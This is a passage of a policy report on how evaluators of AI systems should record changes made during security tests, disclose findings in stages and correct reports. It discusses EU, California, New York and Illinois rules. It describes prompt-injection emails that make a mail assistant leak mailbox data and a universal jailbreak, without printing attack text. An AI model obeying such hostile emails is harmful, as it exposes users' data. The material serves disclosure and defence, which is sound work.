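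The report should name the events that end each present-tense claim:

| Event | What lapses | What can renew it |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier installs a new model version | Every claim about the current attack rate | A retest on the new version |
| The developer changes a filter, rule, tool or network setting | Claims that depend on that part | Replays and a short retest of that part |
| Somebody publishes a working attack | Claims about how hard an attack is to find | A test that starts from the published attack |
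| The developer withdraws a fix | Claims about the fixed version | A new test; until then, the original finding is the best guide |
| The evaluator changes the scoring rule | Comparisons with earlier scores | Rescoring the saved attempts |
| The review date passes without a check | The present tense | A matching hash and a successful live trial |

Scores can stop being comparable even if the system hasn't changed. In the August update to the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI explains that its policies, graders and datasets change over time. It advises readers not to compare scores from earlier cards directly with the new ones unless they appear in the new table.

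The review date is for changes that nobody notices or announces. For a product with weekly updates, a month is probably the longest sensible interval between reviews. The check takes little time if the evaluators have kept the hash and a few fixed probes.

When a claim lapses, the evaluator should presume that the flaws remain but not that the protections do. If the developer replaces C4 with an untested C5, a cautious customer should assume that the three new emails that worked on C4 still work until somebody tries them on C5. The customer shouldn't assume that C5 still stops the 100 old emails, because a change to the assistant's address rules could have let some of them through again.

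## Who is told about the changes, and when

If a flaw leaves someone's mailbox open to attack in June, a report published in August is too late to help, but releasing some details too early would help attackers. Evaluators can address both problems by disclosing in stages: an immediate notice of any flaw that endangers live users, then a full confidential log, then a public summary.

| Audience | When | What they receive |
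|---|---|---|
| Developer | Within hours of a dangerous finding | The working attack, the configuration identifier and the steps to repeat the attack |
| Affected customers | As soon as they can protect themselves, even if there is no fix | What to switch off and which dates to check |
| Regulators | By the legal deadline for incidents; the log when they are entitled to it | What happened, then the full record |
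| Public | After the fix has passed a retest, or on a date agreed beforehand, whichever comes first | A summary of the changes and results |

The developer should be told first because nobody else can repair the system. Customers can often protect themselves before the repair is ready. A law firm that uses the mail assistant, for example, could turn off automatic replies the same afternoon without knowing how the attack works. Delaying the warning doesn't protect anyone if criminals are already using the attack.

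Customers also need to hear about changes that make the product worse. When the pharmacy's strict filter blocks 9 per cent of honest messages, a clinic that sends patients to the assistant should know why some patients come back without answers.

The full log contains the attack text and the filter settings, so a thief would want it. Hurel and colleagues list accidental exposure, stolen credentials and access that lasts longer than needed as security risks of outside evaluation. The evaluators should keep few copies of the log and set an end date for each reader's access.

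### What a public report can leave out

Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who can study a developer's filters learn ways around them, and that these methods could help attackers if they leaked. A public report can therefore leave out attack text, filter thresholds and the topics that a filter tends to miss. Charnock and colleagues also list damage to the developer's reputation among the risks of wider access. A developer might want secrecy for this reason, but it is a poor reason for an evaluator to agree.

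California's rules for the safety documents of frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models, are a useful guide here. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a developer may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It may not redact text just to avoid embarrassment. It must describe and justify each redaction, as far as it safely can, and keep the redacted text for five years.

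A public report can nearly always state that someone changed the system, when they changed it, what kind of change it was, whether it was temporary, and whether anyone independent verified it, because attackers learn very little from these facts. The two exceptions concern timing. If temporary hardening is holding off a live attack, attackers could use its planned end date to decide when to come back, so the developer should publish that date afterwards. If customers install the software themselves, attackers can find the flaw by comparing the versions before and after a fix, so the developer may have to delay the notice until most customers have updated.

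### A model notice

The public notice for the mail assistant might read:

> Independent evaluators tested the mail assistant from 2 to 30 June, and the developer changed it four times during the test. On 5 June, the developer turned off one filter for two test accounts at the evaluators' request. The developer restored the filter on 9 June, and the evaluators confirmed this. Also on 9 June, the developer added a protection to the test accounts, which the evaluators confirmed ended on 19 June. Customers never had this protection, so results from those days don't describe the assistant they use. On 19 June, the developer released a fix to all customers for a flaw that let hostile emails send out information from a user's mailbox. The evaluators found that this fix, which was meant to be permanent, halved the number of successful attacks. On 29 June, the developer released an improved fix to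 all customers, also meant to be permanent. The earlier attacks no longer work, but the evaluators found new ones that do. Until the developer blocks these, customers can reduce the risk by turning off automatic replies. This notice leaves out the text of the attacks and the filter settings because they would help attackers, but the evaluators have seen both.

A developer would want to delete the 29 June entry more than any other, because it reveals to attackers that a weakness remains. But attackers could have guessed that hostile emails sometimes work, and the notice doesn't identify which ones do. Customers need to know about the remaining weakness to decide whether to turn off automatic replies.

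### The dispute over disclosing safeguard bypasses

For ordinary software flaws, researchers and companies have a settled procedure called coordinated disclosure. The researcher reports the flaw privately, the company gets a limited time to fix it, and the researcher then publishes. The AI Security Institute's *From bugs to bypasses*, written with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and published in September 2025, considers how far this approach can work for methods of bypassing an AI system's safeguards.

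The NCSC and AISI broadly favour disclosure programmes for safeguard bypasses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. They expect these programmes to help keep safeguards effective after release and to encourage responsible reporting. They recommend a clear scope, an internal review before the programme opens, and reports that are easy to track and reproduce, for example with unique IDs. (If a system changes weekly, each report should also identify the configuration, or the developer may be unable to reproduce a bypass that worked the day before.) They also warn that sorting the reports takes a lot of work and that having a programme doesn't by itself make a model safer. They leave open how public the programmes should be and how to handle an attack that works on several companies' models.

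In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, published on the website AI Frontiers, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argued that AI developers had copied the worst part of the software industry's disclosure model. OpenAI and Anthropic run reward programmes for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but participants must sign non-disclosure agreements with no end date. Anthropic's agreement covers "even resolved" flaws unless the company consents to disclosure. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they have. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI evidence of a universal jailbreak, including redacted instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automatic reply. Developers also decide for themselves how severe the reports are, often by rules they don't publish.

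Both authors have a stake, since Barton-Cooper finds jailbreaks and Gleave runs an organisation that tests models for developers. They accept that posting a powerful jailbreak before a fix would help criminals, and would let agreements keep prompts and harmful outputs secret. Under their proposal, researchers could describe their work in general terms once the developer has fixed the flaw or an agreed period has passed, and could tell governments and other affected companies. In the longer run they want an independent clearing house to receive reports, coordinate fixes and publish how long each took. Anthropic already has a more open programme for cyber jailbreaks of its Fable 5 model. Anyone can report without a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic.

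Developers' best argument for more secrecy is that jailbreaks are harder to fix than most software bugs. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google considers disclosure programmes the wrong tool because fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines. They reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. The GPT-5.6 case partly supports both sides, because OpenAI could work on the reported jailbreaks before launch but AISI still expected similar ones to turn up. A published method could therefore help attackers long after the developer has blocked the original version.

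That justifies keeping the method secret for longer than is usual in software, but not hiding that a bypass existed, when the developer learned of it, or whether anyone has retested the fix. The secrecy should also end on a fixed date, because if it lasts until the fix is complete, the slowest developers can keep the method secret the longest.

A less creditable reason for secrecy is the fear of being sued. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that developers may avoid documenting risks because the record could help someone prove negligence. The same fear could discourage a developer from keeping a change log. A log showing that a problem was fixed quickly is also evidence of care, but the developer's lawyers may still see it as a risk.

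### Who controls the text

The developer should see a draft of the evaluator's report so that it can correct a wrong version number or point out a sentence that reveals an attack. It should have a deadline for comments, perhaps ten working days. The evaluator should decide what to change, because the report is not independent if the developer can rewrite its conclusions.

The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) counts an external evaluator as independent only if it reaches its conclusions free of the developer's control. The chapter also requires developers to attach available evaluator reports to their own report on the model, on terms that let evaluators keep control over publishing their findings. Attaching a report doesn't imply that the developer agrees with it. Developers must attach reports only as far as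 existing confidentiality obligations allow, so a strict non-disclosure agreement could keep a report out.

The Code also limits how long a developer can delay publication by outside evaluators who get free access to a released model. The developer's disclosure procedure can't hold up publication for more than 30 business days (about six weeks) after the developer learns of the findings, unless the case is exceptional, for example because publication would materially increase the risk. The reward programmes that Barton-Cooper and Gleave criticise have no such limit, and it isn't clear that their participants would count as evaluators under this rule.

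Evaluators may also soften a report without being told to, because they want access to the next model. One remedy is to publish a count of the developer's requests and how the evaluators responded. For example, the evaluators could report that the developer asked for 11 changes to the draft, and that they corrected 8 facts, removed 2 attack details and refused 1 request.

When the two sides disagree about a change to the system, the report should give the agreed facts and both readings of them. The mail assistant's developer might argue that its second fix closed the original finding, F-03. The entry could read:

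> The developer considers F-03 fixed as of 29 June, because the assistant no longer writes to addresses found only in an email. It treats the new attack as a separate flaw. The evaluators keep F-03 open because the assistant still obeys instructions in hostile emails. Both agree that 3 of 20 new emails succeeded on C4.

A reader can then see that the argument is about how to count flaws, and that customers are exposed either way.

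### The European Union's Code of Practice

The Code is voluntary, and developers may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission can enforce the Act against them from 2 August 2026, according to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The safety and security chapter covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. It does not cover products built on those models, such as the pharmacy's assistant.

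Before release, a developer that follows the Code sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models. The report describes the versions on offer and how their protections differ. It compares the model's risks when safeguards are in place with its risks when its abilities are drawn out as fully as possible. It also compares scores across versions and test settings, and describes the access that outside evaluators had. The AI Office should therefore be able to see when a safeguard was loosened for a capability test.

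If a deliberate change to the model materially undermines the case that its risks are acceptable, the developer must update the report before releasing the change. Each update has a changelog with a version number, a date and the reason. The developer sends the update to the AI Office within five business days of approving it internally, without redactions unless national security law requires them. It publishes a shortened version only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

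The changelog, however, records changes to the report, not changes to the system during a test. If a developer tightened a filter on the third day and relaxed it on the tenth, no rule in the chapter would specifically require an entry, and a careless description of the evaluation could leave it out. Developers also may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of external evaluations without the evaluators' express permission, which makes some kinds of hardening more difficult. A developer that follows this rule can't quietly write a patch against the testers' attacks as they arrive.

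The Code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents that a model helped to cause: two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Each deadline runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved. AISI told OpenAI about the July 2026 events six days after detecting them, so under a five-day rule, OpenAI's five days would have started only when AISI told it. A flaw that evaluators find and the developer fixes before it harms anyone doesn't trigger these deadlines.

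### California, New York and Illinois

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new or substantially modified model. They must include the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They don't have to identify the configuration tested, so a developer could truthfully report that an outside institute tested its model and leave out that the filters were off. Each developer's own published framework describes how it decides when a model is "substantially modified", and a filter changed for a week is unlikely to qualify.

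The ban on misleading statements may reach further. If a developer tightens its biological filters for a test and then announces that its safeguards stop 98 per cent of attacks, when they normally stop 85 per cent, that could be a materially misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. But the ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, which might protect a company whose spokesman didn't know about the change. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments added this exemption and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The ban applies only to developers, so a misleading report by an independent evaluator doesn't breach it.

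The law's section on incidents, reproduced by Counsel Stack, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office will publish anonymised totals each year, but a customer won't be able to learn from them whether her own product was involved.

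New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as very similar in scope and substance, apart from Illinois' audits. Like California's law, New York's therefore probably covers assessments before a release but not a dated record of what changed during them. Another firm, Akerman, notes that neither California nor New York has a clear mechanism yet for checking whether a developer follows its own safety framework.

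Under Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue the year before must hire an independent auditor every year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits start on 1 January 2028. Penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) mentions requirements on the auditor's access and on keeping and publishing the results.

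The auditor checks whether the company followed its published framework but doesn't repeat the security tests. If the framework requires staff to log every change during a test and restore loosened safeguards within a day, the auditor can ask for the records. Without either requirement, forgetting to restore a filter may not violate the framework. Customers and evaluators who want the audits to cover test changes should press developers to add these commitments to their frameworks before 2028.

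### Correcting a published report

Suppose an engineer discovers in September, after the mail assistant's report is public, that the test accounts had a second mail filter that wasn't in the settings file. It had been running since noon on 3 June, and customers never had it. The report gives 24 successes in 100 attempts for C0, but the evaluators sent 40 of those 100 emails while the filter was running.

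The evaluators first split the results at the point where the second filter came on. If 20 of the first 60 emails succeeded and 4 of the other 40, the corrected rate for C0 is 20 in 60, or 33 per cent, with an interval of 23 to 46 per cent. The other 40 attempts get their own identifier. The evaluators also have to redo the comparison with the first fix, using the same 60 emails on both sides. If 9 of them succeeded on C3, the fix cut successes from 20 to 9. This holds only if the second filter was off during the C3 tests, so the evaluators have to check every later configuration too. If nobody can establish when the filter came on, they withdraw the C0 figure.

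They then publish a dated correction at the top of the report:

> Correction, 21 September. This report originally gave a success rate of 24 per cent for normal operation (C0). For 40 of the 100 attempts, the test accounts had a filter that customer accounts did not have. The rate for the other 60 attempts is 33 per cent. The developer found the filter on 14 September and told the evaluators the next day. The records don't show who turned it on.

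The last sentence includes only what the evaluators know. They may suspect that somebody wanted a better result, but guessing at motives would start an argument that distracts from the new figure. The old version should stay available under its own version number, because people have quoted it and others will want to see what changed. The evaluators also send the correction to everyone who received the log or the original notice, and ask the developer to correct any advertisement that uses the old rate.

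Under the EU's Code, a developer may have to produce a new version of the Model Report if evidence of a material inaccuracy in the risk assessment materially undermines the case for accepting the model's risks. California's law lets developers amend an incident report when they learn more. It is less clear how the law treats an honest public claim that later turns out to be wrong, because the good-faith exception depends on the circumstances in which the developer made the claim. A developer that repeats the old figure after reading the correction would find it much harder to rely on that exception.
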